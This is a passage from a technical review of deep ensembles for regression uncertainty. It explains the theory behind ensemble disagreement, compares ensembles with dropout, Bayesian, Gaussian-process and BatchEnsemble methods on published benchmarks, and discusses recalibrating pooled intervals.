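They suggest replacing each spike with a narrow Gaussian over the weights of the network's last layer, which they can fit after training. In one simulation with 200 training examples and ten networks, the standard ensemble's 95% intervals for the true curve contained it at fewer than 60% of test inputs. With the Gaussians, the intervals contained it at every test input, so they may have been too wide.

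The correction did not affect coverage of the targets. On a chemical toxicity dataset with 437 training examples, it raised the ratio of disagreement to noise variance from 0.030 to 0.088 for five networks, but the total intervals covered 95.4% of test targets either way. The correction matters mainly to someone who wants to know the mean, such as the average delay on a route.

### Very wide networks

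Real networks aren't linear in their weights, but extremely wide ones behave almost as if they were. Researchers describe their training with the neural tangent kernel, Θ, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction at another. For an infinitely wide network trained to convergence on squared error, He and colleagues give the final prediction as

f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y)

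where f₀ is the network's function before training, X the training inputs and Y their targets. Training starts from the random function f₀ and adds a correction that makes it pass through the targets. The part that depends on Y is the same for every member. The members disagree because the corrections do not remove all of f₀ away from the training inputs, just as training leaves w₂ in place in the linear model.

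This disagreement resembles a Bayesian posterior but generally isn't one. The predictions would be posterior samples if the covariance of f₀ were Θ, the kernel that governs training. In a standard network, the covariance of f₀ is a smaller kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer, while Θ also includes the effect of training all the earlier layers.

He et al. add the missing variation by giving each member an extra random function that training cannot change. In the infinite-width limit, this makes the members exact posterior samples, and they prove that the ensemble's predictions are more conservative than those of a standard ensemble. The theory assumes squared error, so it applies more directly to MSE ensembles than to networks that learn their own noise variance.

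*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) gives another objection to the Bayesian reading. Finding several good solutions doesn't guarantee finding them in the proportions that the posterior assigns. The paper adds a repulsion term that pushes members apart during training. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists places where such a term can act, including the weights, the internal features and the predictions. Repelling weights has a weakness, since two networks with very different weights can make the same predictions.

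### Does disagreement measure model size?

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, reach a less Bayesian conclusion. They study models with a fixed layer of D random features and a trained output layer, where D exceeds the number of training examples N. Each member draws its own features and fits the same targets exactly. Under mild assumptions, they prove that the average of infinitely many such members equals a single model with infinitely many features, f_∞. The disagreement is therefore

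Var[f(x)] = E[(f(x) − f_∞(x))²]

which is the expected squared change in the prediction if one made a member infinitely wide. It measures the effect of limited model size, not of limited data.

If the features are Gaussian, the disagreement is proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process (a standard Bayesian model for functions) divided by D − N − 1, where D is the number of features and N is the number of training examples. With the same 12 training examples, doubling the number of features from 200 to 400 would roughly halve the disagreement. With more realistic features, the disagreement is no longer proportional to the posterior variance. In an example with six training points, Dern and colleagues found that the two had clearly different shapes across the inputs.

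Disagreement vanishes with width in Dern and colleagues' theory but not in He and colleagues' because only the latter's networks start from a random initial function. Dern and colleagues start the trained weights at zero, so their ensemble members differ only in their features, and these differences average out as the model grows. In He and colleagues' networks, the random initial function remains however wide the network is. Ordinary deep networks have both sources of disagreement, and neither theory shows how much each contributes.

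Experiments with classifiers support the link to model size. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that four small networks disagreed most on the images where a single network four times as wide would have improved the prediction most. The disagreement also closely followed the uncertainty in individual members' predictions. This second pattern might not hold in regression, where a network can predict a small noise variance and still disagree with the other members about the mean.

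The safest interpretation is that disagreement shows how much a prediction depends on arbitrary choices in training. Large disagreement is a good reason to distrust the prediction, but small disagreement is a weaker reason to trust it, because all members may have the same noise, penalty and design limitations.

### Forcing members to differ

If random starting weights give too little variety, one could reward the members for disagreeing. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four ways to encourage or discourage disagreement.

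Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.49% to 71.10% with moderate and to 70.16% with strong encouragement. Discouraging disagreement usually did little harm to large networks.

Abe and colleagues think this happens because large classifiers are already correct and confident on most images. When every member gives the right class a probability near 1, they can disagree only if some of them lower that probability. Abe and colleagues looked at the test images most affected by encouraging disagreement, and found that a standard ensemble would have classified most of them correctly.

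Regression is different because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues confirm that large regression ensembles can benefit from encouraged disagreement. But the same cancellation creates a new problem. One of their methods, written for squared error, minimises

(y − μ*)² + (1 + γ) × disagreement

where μ* is the pooled mean, and a negative γ encourages disagreement. At γ = 0, this is the members' average squared error. At γ = −1, disagreement costs nothing. Two members could predict 10 + c and 10 − c days for a shipment that took 10, and the loss would be zero for any c. The disagreement would be c², a number with no connection to the uncertainty about the shipment. Even with milder encouragement, the amount of disagreement partly reflects the choice of γ, so anyone who uses it in an interval should check it against held-out errors.

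Members can also differ in ways that don't directly reduce their accuracy, for example by using different network designs. Abe and colleagues compared over 1,000 mixed-design ensembles with single-design ones and found that mixing designs helped slightly. Using better individual networks helped much more, although those networks disagreed less.

### When members hardly disagree

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights don't always disagree much. Vieira and colleagues compare the typical 5% gain in probability density from their graph ensembles with gains of roughly 20% in earlier work on images. Disagreement in the graph ensembles was also far smaller than the noise variance, whereas an often-cited vision study found it about five times larger.

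The comparison with images may exaggerate how unusual graphs are. By the same measure, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' test NLLs for the seven tabular datasets above correspond to gains of 3% to 26% on six and a loss of about 2% on Naval, so a gain of 5% is well within the range. The small disagreement between graph networks is stronger evidence that something limits their variety.

Vieira and colleagues checked whether the members had found the same weights. They averaged the weights of several members into one network, which should work well if the weights are close. The averaged network generally did worse than a single member. The members had therefore reached different weights that computed nearly the same function.

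Their explanation is that combining information from neighbouring points, or nodes, makes the predictions at those nodes similar. The members also agree at the training nodes because they fit the same targets there. If their predictions match at the training nodes and change only gradually between neighbours, they cannot differ much elsewhere.

Vieira and colleagues turn this into a bound. Define a prediction's energy as the sum of its squared differences across all connected pairs of nodes. If the members fit the training nodes exactly and their average energy is at most ρ, then

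total disagreement ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

where E_min is the lowest energy that fits the training targets, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. Take a sensor on a road between two others whose speeds are in the training data and equal. Then E_min = 0 and λ = 2, so with ρ = 0.5 the variance at the middle sensor is at most 0.25. If ten unmeasured sensors instead form a chain leading away from a single measured one, λ falls to about 0.022. The bound on their total variance rises to about 22, or roughly 2.2 per sensor.

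The bound is consistent with the results on the Chameleon dataset, where neighbouring nodes often have different targets. The members disagreed more relative to the noise on this dataset, and the ensemble gained the most. But the bound doesn't show that trained graph networks must have low energy. It also applies only to predictions for individual nodes, so it can't explain the small disagreement on QM9, where the networks predict one value for a whole molecule.

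Smoothness doesn't rule out useful uncertainty estimates either. On the PEMS traffic data, a Bayesian graph network that sampled its weights had an NLL of 1.32, much better than the deep ensemble's 2.39.

Vieira and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between the members is more useful on unfamiliar parts of a graph. They trained on nodes whose neighbours have few connections to one another and tested on nodes in tightly connected groups. On Artnetviews, a regression dataset, the ensemble's R² fell from 0.599 on an ordinary split to 0.360 on the shifted one, but using five networks instead of one still raised the probability density by less than 3%. On Tolokers2, a classification dataset, the gain in probability was below 1%.

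## How do deep ensembles compare with other uncertainty methods?

Training several networks from scratch is a simple way to get a spread of predictions, but it takes a lot of compute. Other methods get a spread from a single training run, calculate it with a formula, or use no neural network at all.

### How the other methods work

Like deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, variational networks, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, SWAG and BatchEnsemble all give several predictions for the same input, but each method obtains them differently. If each prediction has a mean and a noise variance, a user can pool them and compute an interval exactly as with a deep ensemble.

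Dropout switches off a random share p of a network's hidden units at each training step, usually to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off after training and runs the network several times per input. It needs only one training run, but ten passes take as much computation as running ten networks. Suppose one unit adds 3 days to a shipment's predicted time, and p is 0.1. The method scales up the surviving units to keep the average at 3, so the unit contributes 3.33 days in nine-tenths of the passes and nothing in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 1 day. With the same weights and dropout rate, the standard deviation would be 1 day whether the company had 40 records or 40,000. Gillis and Trappenberg list this dependence on the dropout rate as one of the method's limitations, since the same setting also controls how strongly dropout regularises the network.

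A variational network learns a Gaussian for each weight instead of a single value, so it has twice as many parameters. Training minimises

E[total NLL over the training data] + KL(q ‖ prior)

where q is the learned distribution over the weights, the expectation is over weights drawn from q, and the KL divergence measures how far q has moved from the prior. For each prediction, the method draws several sets of weights from q and runs the network with each. The usual version treats the weights as independent and settles around one solution, which Gillis and Trappenberg give as the reason it tends to underestimate uncertainty.

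Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the posterior itself, not from a simpler approximation. It treats the current weights as a ball on a surface whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path through many small gradient steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples converge to the posterior. In the full-batch version, every gradient step uses the whole training set, which takes so much computation that the method serves mainly as a reference for judging faster ones. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Izmailov and colleagues used it this way in 2021 and found that approximations needing less computation often differed substantially from the reference posterior. That doesn't show that the approximations gave worse intervals, because the exact posterior can also give poor intervals if its prior or noise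 model is poor.

The Laplace approximation adds uncertainty to a network after ordinary training. It measures how sharply the penalised loss curves around the final weights, stores the curvatures in a matrix H, and treats the posterior as a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. If g(x) lists how much the prediction at x changes with each weight, the variance of the predicted mean is approximately

g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

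Adding the noise variance gives an interval without sampling. The formula is exact in the linear shipment model, where it gives the Bayesian standard deviations of 1.8 days for a shipment going 200 km farther and 6 days for one that is three tonnes heavier. For a large network, H has far too many entries to compute in full. The most practical versions cover only the last layer, so they leave out uncertainty about the features.

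SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) records the weights at many points late in a single training run, fits a Gaussian to them and draws new weights from it. Training takes little more compute than usual, but all the samples stay near one solution. MultiSWAG repeats the procedure from several random starts, which closes much of the gap to deep ensembles, according to Gillis and Trappenberg.

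Evidential regression needs only one network and one forward pass. The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The prediction is a Student's t-distribution centred on γ, with 2α degrees of freedom and squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να), and its quantiles give the prediction interval. The method uses β/(α − 1) as the noise variance and β/(ν(α − 1)) as the variance of the mean, but the likelihood can't determine this split. With α = 3, for example, the settings β = 2, ν = 1 and β = 3, ν = 3 give the same t-distribution for any γ, so they fit any data equally well. Yet the first gives a noise variance of 1 and a variance of the mean of 1, while the second gives 1.5 and 0.5. The split therefore depends on an extra penalty in the loss, and Gillis and Trappenberg name sensitivity to such penalties as a known weakness of evidential methods.

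A Gaussian process has no network weights. Its user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which says how closely the targets at two inputs should be related. For training inputs X with targets y (centred on zero) and noise variance τ², the prediction at x is a Gaussian with

mean = k(x, X) [K + τ²I]⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + τ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x) + τ²

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. Nothing is random, and with the usual kernels the variance grows away from the data at a rate that the kernel sets. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long.

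BatchEnsemble trains several members that share most of their weights. In each layer, member m uses

Wₘ = W ∘ (rₘ sₘᵀ)

where W is the shared weight matrix, rₘ and sₘ are short vectors belonging to that member, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. In a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs, W has 1,024 weights and each member adds 64. Ten members therefore need 1,664 numbers instead of 10,240, not counting biases. The saving is in memory more than arithmetic, because each member's signals still have to pass through W separately, although a parallel processor can handle them all in one batch.

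### The 2017 benchmark

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout and probabilistic backpropagation, a method related to variational networks. They used ten tabular datasets from the UCI repository, including the seven they used to test the parts of the recipe. The table shows six of the ten. The last column is calculated from dropout's RMSE, as explained below.

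| Dataset | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, ensemble | NLL, dropout | NLL, ensemble | NLL, constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.04 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Power plant | 4.02 | 4.11 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 2.81 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.71 | 2.89 | 2.83 | 2.89 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.52 |
| Year Prediction MSD | 8.85 | 8.89 | 3.59 | 3.35 | 3.60 |

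The ensemble had a lower NLL than dropout on eight of the ten datasets and was practically level with it on the other two, Concrete and Wine. But dropout had the lower RMSE on eight of the ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues think this is because their networks minimised the NLL instead of the squared error, which fits the evidence that training on the NLL can make the predicted mean less accurate.

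The comparison was uneven. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took the other methods' results from those methods' original papers, so they did not control for differences in tuning. They also compared an ensemble of five trained networks with a single network.

The last column gives the average NLL of a forecaster who uses dropout's means and attaches the same standard deviation, equal to dropout's RMSE, to every prediction. Dropout's actual NLL is within about 0.06 of this figure on all eight datasets where the published RMSE has enough digits for the calculation, so dropout scored about as if its intervals had the same width everywhere. The ensemble's input-dependent noise variance therefore probably explains much of its large lead on Energy and Yacht. On Energy, a single mean-variance network had an NLL of 1.61, so pooling accounts for only 0.23 of the ensemble's 0.61 lead over dropout.

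### Giving every method the same loss

A fairer test gives dropout a variance output too. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) did this on two tabular regression datasets, California (housing data, 20,640 rows) and Diabetes (442 patients), and on two time series. All the regression models were trained with the Gaussian NLL. The tabular models had two hidden layers of 32 units, and both kinds of ensemble had ten members. No method was tuned individually, which treats them equally, but the fixed settings may suit some methods better than others.

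On California, the deep ensemble had the best NLL, with BatchEnsemble close behind and about equally accurate. On Diabetes, the two tied with dropout. The variances show how the methods differed (both targets run from 0 to 1):

| Method | California: noise | California: disagreement | Diabetes: noise | Diabetes: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.011 | – | 0.025 | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
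| BatchEnsemble | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.027 |

All four methods learned about the same noise variance, but dropout roughly doubled the total variance. On the California data, every method's intervals were too wide, and the single network was the best calibrated because it added no variance to the learned noise.

On both time series, BatchEnsemble had the lowest error and NLL, ahead of the deep ensemble. Blørstad and colleagues suggest that sharing weights may have made these recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, more stable to train. One of the series had only 397 monthly values, so a regularising effect from the shared weights is plausible.

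The methods had different numbers of parameters. For California, BatchEnsemble had 3,704, the deep ensemble 14,100 and the dropout network 1,410. BatchEnsemble was about a quarter the size of the deep ensemble but 2.6 times the size of one network, because the member vectors add proportionally more parameters when the layers are small. A single network with 3,704 parameters would have been a useful extra baseline.

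Results on images are much less favourable to BatchEnsemble. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10. The test NLL was 0.237 for a single network, 0.230 for BatchEnsemble, 0.210 for dropout and 0.152 for a deep ensemble. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and almost always predicted the same label.

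Blørstad and colleagues suspect that BatchEnsemble's members can't differ enough in the convolutional networks used for images, but acknowledge that this can't explain the result of the digits experiment, which used an ordinary feed-forward network. Training length may also matter. Zamyatin and colleagues trained for 75 epochs, and note that the method's inventors got better results with larger networks and 250 to 375 epochs.

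The variances above suggest another reason for the conflict. On familiar tabular data, the deep ensemble's members hardly disagreed either, so BatchEnsemble had almost no disagreement to reproduce. Its good results show that it is a substitute that uses fewer resources where disagreement is small, but they are weak evidence that it can replace a deep ensemble where disagreement matters.

### Tuning each method separately

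Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, did far more tuning. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, and a neural network can do this much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation. For each method, the team tried 500 combinations of network design and training settings on each of six elements and 250 on a larger carbon dataset, for a total of 16,250 networks across all methods.

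Their "deep ensemble" was an MSE ensemble of the ten best networks from the search. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, a single mean-variance network, a single mixture density network, and a variational network with a variance output. The mean-variance network's loss was the Gaussian NLL plus a squared-error term for the energy, which kept the predicted variance from growing out of control. All methods had the same search budget, but the ensemble, dropout and the variational network each needed ten passes per prediction, while the other two needed one.

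The single-pass networks did well on the six elements. The mixture density network had the lowest calibration error for forces on copper and molybdenum, the mean-variance network on lithium and silicon, the variational network on germanium, and the ensemble only on nickel. The ensemble was stronger on energies, ranking at or near the top for every element except germanium. Dropout was the worst on average. Where a single-pass network matched the ensemble, it used about a tenth of the computation per prediction.

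The calibration error in this study needs some care. It is the square root of the average of (σ − |error|)², where σ is the stated standard deviation. If the errors are Gaussian with true standard deviation τ, the expected value of the squared term is

σ² − 1.6στ + τ²

which is lowest at σ = 0.8τ. A model that states 0.6τ gets about the same score as one that states τ correctly, although its 90% intervals would contain only about 67% of targets. The score is therefore lenient towards understated errors. Since the ensemble tended to understate its errors, while the mean-variance and mixture networks slightly overstated theirs, the score probably favoured the ensemble. This makes the single-pass networks' results on forces more convincing and the ensemble's lead on energies less so.

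The carbon dataset gave a different ranking. Its 6,066 structures fall into 17 types, some very common and some rare. The ensemble had the lowest force calibration error on every type except the two most common. On many of the rarer types, the networks with a variance output predicted much larger errors than they actually made, and their calibration error over the whole dataset was three to five times the ensemble's.

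Wimer and colleagues also pooled mean-variance networks in one experiment, on copper. The member with the lowest force error outperformed the pool of ten on every measure except energy error. The best member can be much better than average, so this result is consistent with the rule that pooling is at least as accurate as the average member. The ten networks also differed in design and quality, unlike the members of a standard deep ensemble. Still, a user with a large training budget might do better to spend it on finding one good network.

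### Gaussian processes on graphs

The strongest results against deep ensembles come from Gaussian processes on graphs, whose kernels treat well-connected points as closely related. On the PEMS traffic data, Vieira and colleagues found that a graph Gaussian process had an NLL of 0.98, compared with 2.39 for the deep ensemble, which did worse than a constant Gaussian. The graph Gaussian process also had a lower RMSE, 11.1 against 13.6. They point out that the task suited it, since traffic speed changes smoothly along the roads and the data had no informative features for a neural network to use.

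*Practical Non-Stationary Graph Gaussian Processes* (Kumar and Borovitskiy, 2026) extended the comparison to five networks of sensors and weather stations. Its kernels also use a measure of how variable each location is, usually calculated from other days' data. One learned number controls whether a variable location influences its neighbours more or less than usual, and some versions learn a separate number for each region.

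The rival deep ensemble had five graph networks trained with the Gaussian NLL, and received the same measure of variability as an input. The networks used one fixed group of settings. For the Gaussian processes, the headline results show the version that did best on the test data, which flatters them. Kumar and Borovitskiy therefore also report results for versions chosen on separate validation data. All figures are NLLs:

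| Dataset (locations) | Process chosen on test data | Process chosen on validation data | Deep ensemble | Deep ensemble, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles traffic (207) | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.14 |
| Bay Area traffic (325) | 1.27 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.32 |
| London air quality (52) | 1.45 | 1.70 | 5.42 | 1.91 |
| US fine particles (987) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| California temperature (649) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

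When selection used validation data, the Gaussian processes lost much of their lead on the Bay Area traffic data, but they still had lower average NLLs than the ensemble on all five datasets. Because selection required separate data, they achieved this with only 50% of the locations for training, instead of 70%.

The last column shows the results after multiplying all the ensemble's variances on a dataset by one constant. The best constant was 2.73 for Los Angeles and 9.97 for London, so the ensemble was badly overconfident on both. After rescaling, it had the lowest NLL of any method on Los Angeles, though not by a statistically significant margin. This suggests that its variances there were roughly right relative to each other but too small. Kumar and Borovitskiy fitted the constants on the test data, so this column is only a diagnostic.

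The results depended heavily on the choice of kernel. On California temperatures, a simpler version with one learned number for the whole state matched the deep ensemble on average, though the ensemble was significantly better in four of the twelve months and significantly worse in two. A Gaussian process whose kernel uses features learned by a neural network did worse than the ensemble on four of the five datasets. On fine particles, its NLL was 2.16, compared with 1.15 for the ensemble.

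These comparisons did not give each method the same computing time. Fitting a Gaussian process to 690 training locations took only about four minutes on one processor core, but the time grows with the cube of the number of examples, so the same calculation would be impractical with hundreds of thousands of them. Borovitskiy co-wrote both studies and helped to develop the graph kernels they build on, so a comparison by another group, with tuned ensembles, would be useful.

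### What the ranking depends on

The most important difference between these studies is which methods learned a noise variance. In the 2017 benchmark, only the deep ensemble's scores reflected a noise variance that changed with the input. In Wimer and colleagues' benchmark, the ensemble had no noise variance, but several other methods did. In both studies, methods with a learned variance scored better on much of the familiar data, so neither study isolates the effect of using several networks. Blørstad and colleagues came closer to isolating it by giving every method the same loss, and they found small differences between the two kinds of ensemble.

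Rescaling can also change how the methods rank. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard partly because they consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods in two benchmarks, by Ovadia and colleagues (2019) and Gustafsson and colleagues (2020). But they also cite later work, by Ashukha and colleagues (2020) and Rahaman and Thiery (2021), which found that the advantage on familiar data shrinks once the competing models are properly calibrated. Much of this literature concerns classification, but the Los Angeles traffic result shows that the scale of the variances can also decide a regression comparison. In that case, it made the ensemble do worse. Anyone who plans to recalibrate should therefore compare methods after recalibration, using held-out data.

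None of these regression studies gave every method the same total computation. A matched comparison would compare an ensemble of five networks with a single network given five times the computation for a larger model, longer training or a wider search. Wimer and colleagues came closest by using equal search budgets, and their single networks often performed about as well as the ensembles on the evenly sampled elements.

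A Gaussian process with a suitable kernel builds in prior knowledge that a network would have to learn from data, such as that neighbouring roads have similar speeds. It is a sensible first choice when such a kernel exists and the training set has at most a few thousand examples. For larger problems without an obvious kernel, the natural baseline is a single mean-variance network, tuned and rescaled on held-out data. A deep ensemble should beat that baseline by enough to justify running five networks for every prediction.

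## Are the intervals calibrated on familiar data, and how are they corrected?

Even on inputs that resemble the training data, a deep ensemble's 90% intervals may contain far more or far less than 90% of the targets. Variance collapse makes the intervals too narrow, and pooling the members' predictions makes them wider. The two effects sometimes cancel, but the method doesn't ensure that they do.

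### How pooling changes coverage

Suppose each member's prediction of an arrival time has an expected squared error of 4, and the variance of the members' means is 1. Averaging the means lowers the expected squared error to 3. If each member correctly predicts a variance of 4, the pooled variance is 4 + 1 = 5, which is too large by twice the variance of the means. The table shows how many arrivals the 90% intervals would contain if the errors were Gaussian, in this case and when the members' predicted variances are too small.

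| Variance stated by each member | Coverage, one member | Coverage, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 90.0% |
| 0.25 (nearly collapsed) | 31.9% | 71.2% |

In the middle row, the individual networks are badly overconfident, but pooling them produces a perfectly calibrated ensemble. In the bottom row, the networks disagree far too little to make up for the missing variance.

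Yang and Yee (2023), in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, derived the same excess of twice the disagreement and measured how pooling affected a problem in aerospace engineering. Their networks predicted six force and moment coefficients of a missile from its speed, angles and fin positions, using 9,800 examples from a simulator. They trained ensembles of different sizes with the Gaussian NLL. They then looked for the one number that, multiplied by all the pooled standard deviations, gave the best NLL on 980 held-out examples. Averaged over the six coefficients, this number was 0.771 for two networks, 0.345 for four, 0.186 for eight and 0.135 for sixteen. The largest ensemble's standard deviations were therefore about seven times too large. (The paper's abstract describes this as underestimating uncertainty, but the results show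 the opposite.)

Pooling calibrated members can't explain numbers that small. If each member had the correct variance and their errors were independent, the best factor for M networks would be about 1/√(2M − 1), or 0.26 for eight and 0.18 for sixteen. Going from two networks to sixteen would also have cut the RMSE by about two-thirds, but Yang and Yee found hardly any difference in accuracy. Some members probably predicted variances that were too large even before pooling. A few such networks would be enough, since one very large value can dominate an average of variances.

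Among other ensembles, Regier's pools of ten networks gave intervals that were too wide, while Kumar and Borovitskiy's graph ensembles gave intervals that were much too narrow on two datasets. Held-out data are needed to show which error a particular ensemble makes.

### Averaging quantiles instead of distributions

The standard recipe averages the members' distributions and keeps the variance of the resulting mixture. Another option is to average the members' quantiles at each probability level. At the 5% level, for example, this means averaging the values below which 5% of each member's probability lies. When all the members are Gaussian, the result is a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of theirs.

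For the three members that predicted 10, 12 and 14 days with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2, averaging quantiles gives a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1.33. The 90% interval then runs from 9.8 to 14.2 days instead of 8.4 to 15.6, because the members' disagreement no longer affects the width. In the coverage example, intervals built this way would contain 94.2%, 82.1% and 36.5% of arrivals in the three cases. Averaging quantiles is better than the standard recipe when the members are calibrated and worse when they are overconfident.

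Schulz, Köhler and Lerch (2026), in *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles*, compared the two methods on 12 datasets, ranging in size from 308 yacht measurements to 378,833 examples of wind data. Their networks predicted a Gaussian, a flexible quantile curve or a histogram. They use "deep ensemble" for any group of network predictions, and they built theirs in seven ways, including random initialisation, bagging, BatchEnsemble and several kinds of dropout. The ensembles had 2 to 20 members, and the main score was the CRPS.

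With Gaussian outputs, averaging quantiles and averaging distributions each won about half the time. With histograms, averaging quantiles won in three cases out of four. It also tended to win more often on larger datasets, although averaging distributions was clearly better on Wine and on Protein, one of the largest.

Much of the difference came from how well calibrated the members were. On Kin8nm, a dataset about a robot arm, the Bayesian networks with Gaussian outputs that Schulz and colleagues used were overconfident. Averaging their distributions made the forecasts too wide, while averaging their quantiles made them nearly calibrated. On the small Boston housing dataset, bagged Gaussian networks were so overconfident that averaging distributions gave calibrated forecasts, while averaging quantiles removed only a little of the overconfidence. Across all the experiments, averaging distributions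 did best when the members' intervals covered too few targets, and averaging quantiles did best when the members were calibrated or too cautious.

Schulz and colleagues also tested an adjustable version, in which the combined quantile at level p is

Q(p) = a + w Σ Qₘ(p)

where Qₘ(p) is member m's quantile, and validation data determine a and w. With a = 0 and w = 1/M, this is the plain average. Fitting both numbers gave the best CRPS more often than any other method in the study, but the results varied more when validation data were scarce. One drawback is that w rescales the predicted mean as well as the width. If w is 10% above 1/M, a prediction of 12 days becomes 13.2, and the constant a can undo this shift exactly for only one value of the mean.

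On average, two members gave almost half of the possible improvement in CRPS and eight gave about 90%. These figures are close to the 50% and 87.5% that the 1/M rule for squared error predicts. Schulz and colleagues recommend about ten members.

### Why calibrate after pooling?

Recalibration can correct either each network or the finished ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery (2020; final version 2021) studied this choice for classifiers in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*. They used temperature scaling, which raises every class probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature τ above 1 makes the predictions less confident, and one below 1 makes them more confident. The best τ is the one that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data.

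These are their results on the full CIFAR-100 training set, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Calibration error here is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 |
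| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 |

Pooling improved the calibration of the original networks because they were overconfident. After Rahaman and Thiery calibrated each network separately, pooling made the ensemble much too cautious, and its calibration error was larger than that of the uncorrected single networks. They argue that most early studies pooled mildly overconfident networks, which led people to believe that ensembling itself produces calibration.

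They also tried sharing one temperature across all the networks, chosen by the score of the pooled prediction. The best temperature left the individual networks slightly overconfident, which roughly offset the effect of pooling. Applying a temperature after pooling is simpler and worked about as well.

The problem was worse when Rahaman and Thiery trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used mixup, which trains networks on blends of images and makes their predictions less confident. The calibration error rose from 7.3 for one network to 13.9 for an ensemble of fifteen. It fell to 3.2 when they pooled the predictions and then fitted a temperature on only 50 held-out images. Fitting the temperature on the training images did not work.

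The same argument applies to regression. Correcting each member's variance before pooling can make the pooled intervals too wide. In the top row of the coverage example, pooling calibrated members gives 96.6% coverage instead of 90%. A correction fitted to the pooled mean and standard deviation accounts for the effect of pooling.

### Tuning members as a group

People usually tune recalibration, along with several other settings, on a single network and then apply the result to the whole ensemble. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) tested whether tuning these settings on the ensemble's validation score works better. Tuning each network separately doesn't account for the error removed by combining their predictions, so it can rule out settings that make each network slightly worse but the ensemble better.

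They ran experiments on four classification tasks, involving photographs, molecules, forest-cover records and news articles, with four or eight networks per ensemble. They considered three choices:

- **Weight decay**, a penalty on large weights. On three of the four tasks, the ensemble did best with a weaker penalty than a single network. The benefit was small. The error rate on molecules fell from 19.22% to 18.47%, while on forest cover the error rate improved slightly and the calibration error got worse.
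- **Temperature.** Choosing one temperature for the ensemble was generally better than choosing one for each member, but the gains were often modest. On the molecules, it could make calibration worse.
- **Early stopping.** Stopping all the networks when the ensemble's validation NLL stopped improving consistently gave lower error and NLL than stopping each one at its own best point. Members trained for longer and usually became less calibrated individually, but the ensemble's calibration improved on three tasks and held steady on the fourth.

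Temperature scaling gave no significant further benefit after joint early stopping. This makes sense if the longer training had already made the members overconfident enough to offset the uncertainty added by pooling.

Joint early stopping is easy to try, but in regression with the Gaussian NLL, longer training can make the predicted variances collapse, a risk that these experiments could not detect. Users should monitor the pooled NLL on held-out data and still check coverage after stopping.

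Choosing settings jointly requires examples that no member has trained on. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that holding out the same 1–5% of the data from every member usually worked best for temperature scaling, because larger shares left too little for training. When data are scarce, they suggest overlapping held-out sets, in which each member shares half of its set with one neighbour and half with another. Every example then helps train some members, and each neighbouring pair can still be evaluated on data that neither has seen.

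### Rescaling the standard deviation

The simplest correction for regression multiplies every pooled standard deviation by the same number s. For held-out examples with standardised errors zᵢ = (yᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ, the average NLL is, up to a constant,

log s + (average of zᵢ²) / (2s²)

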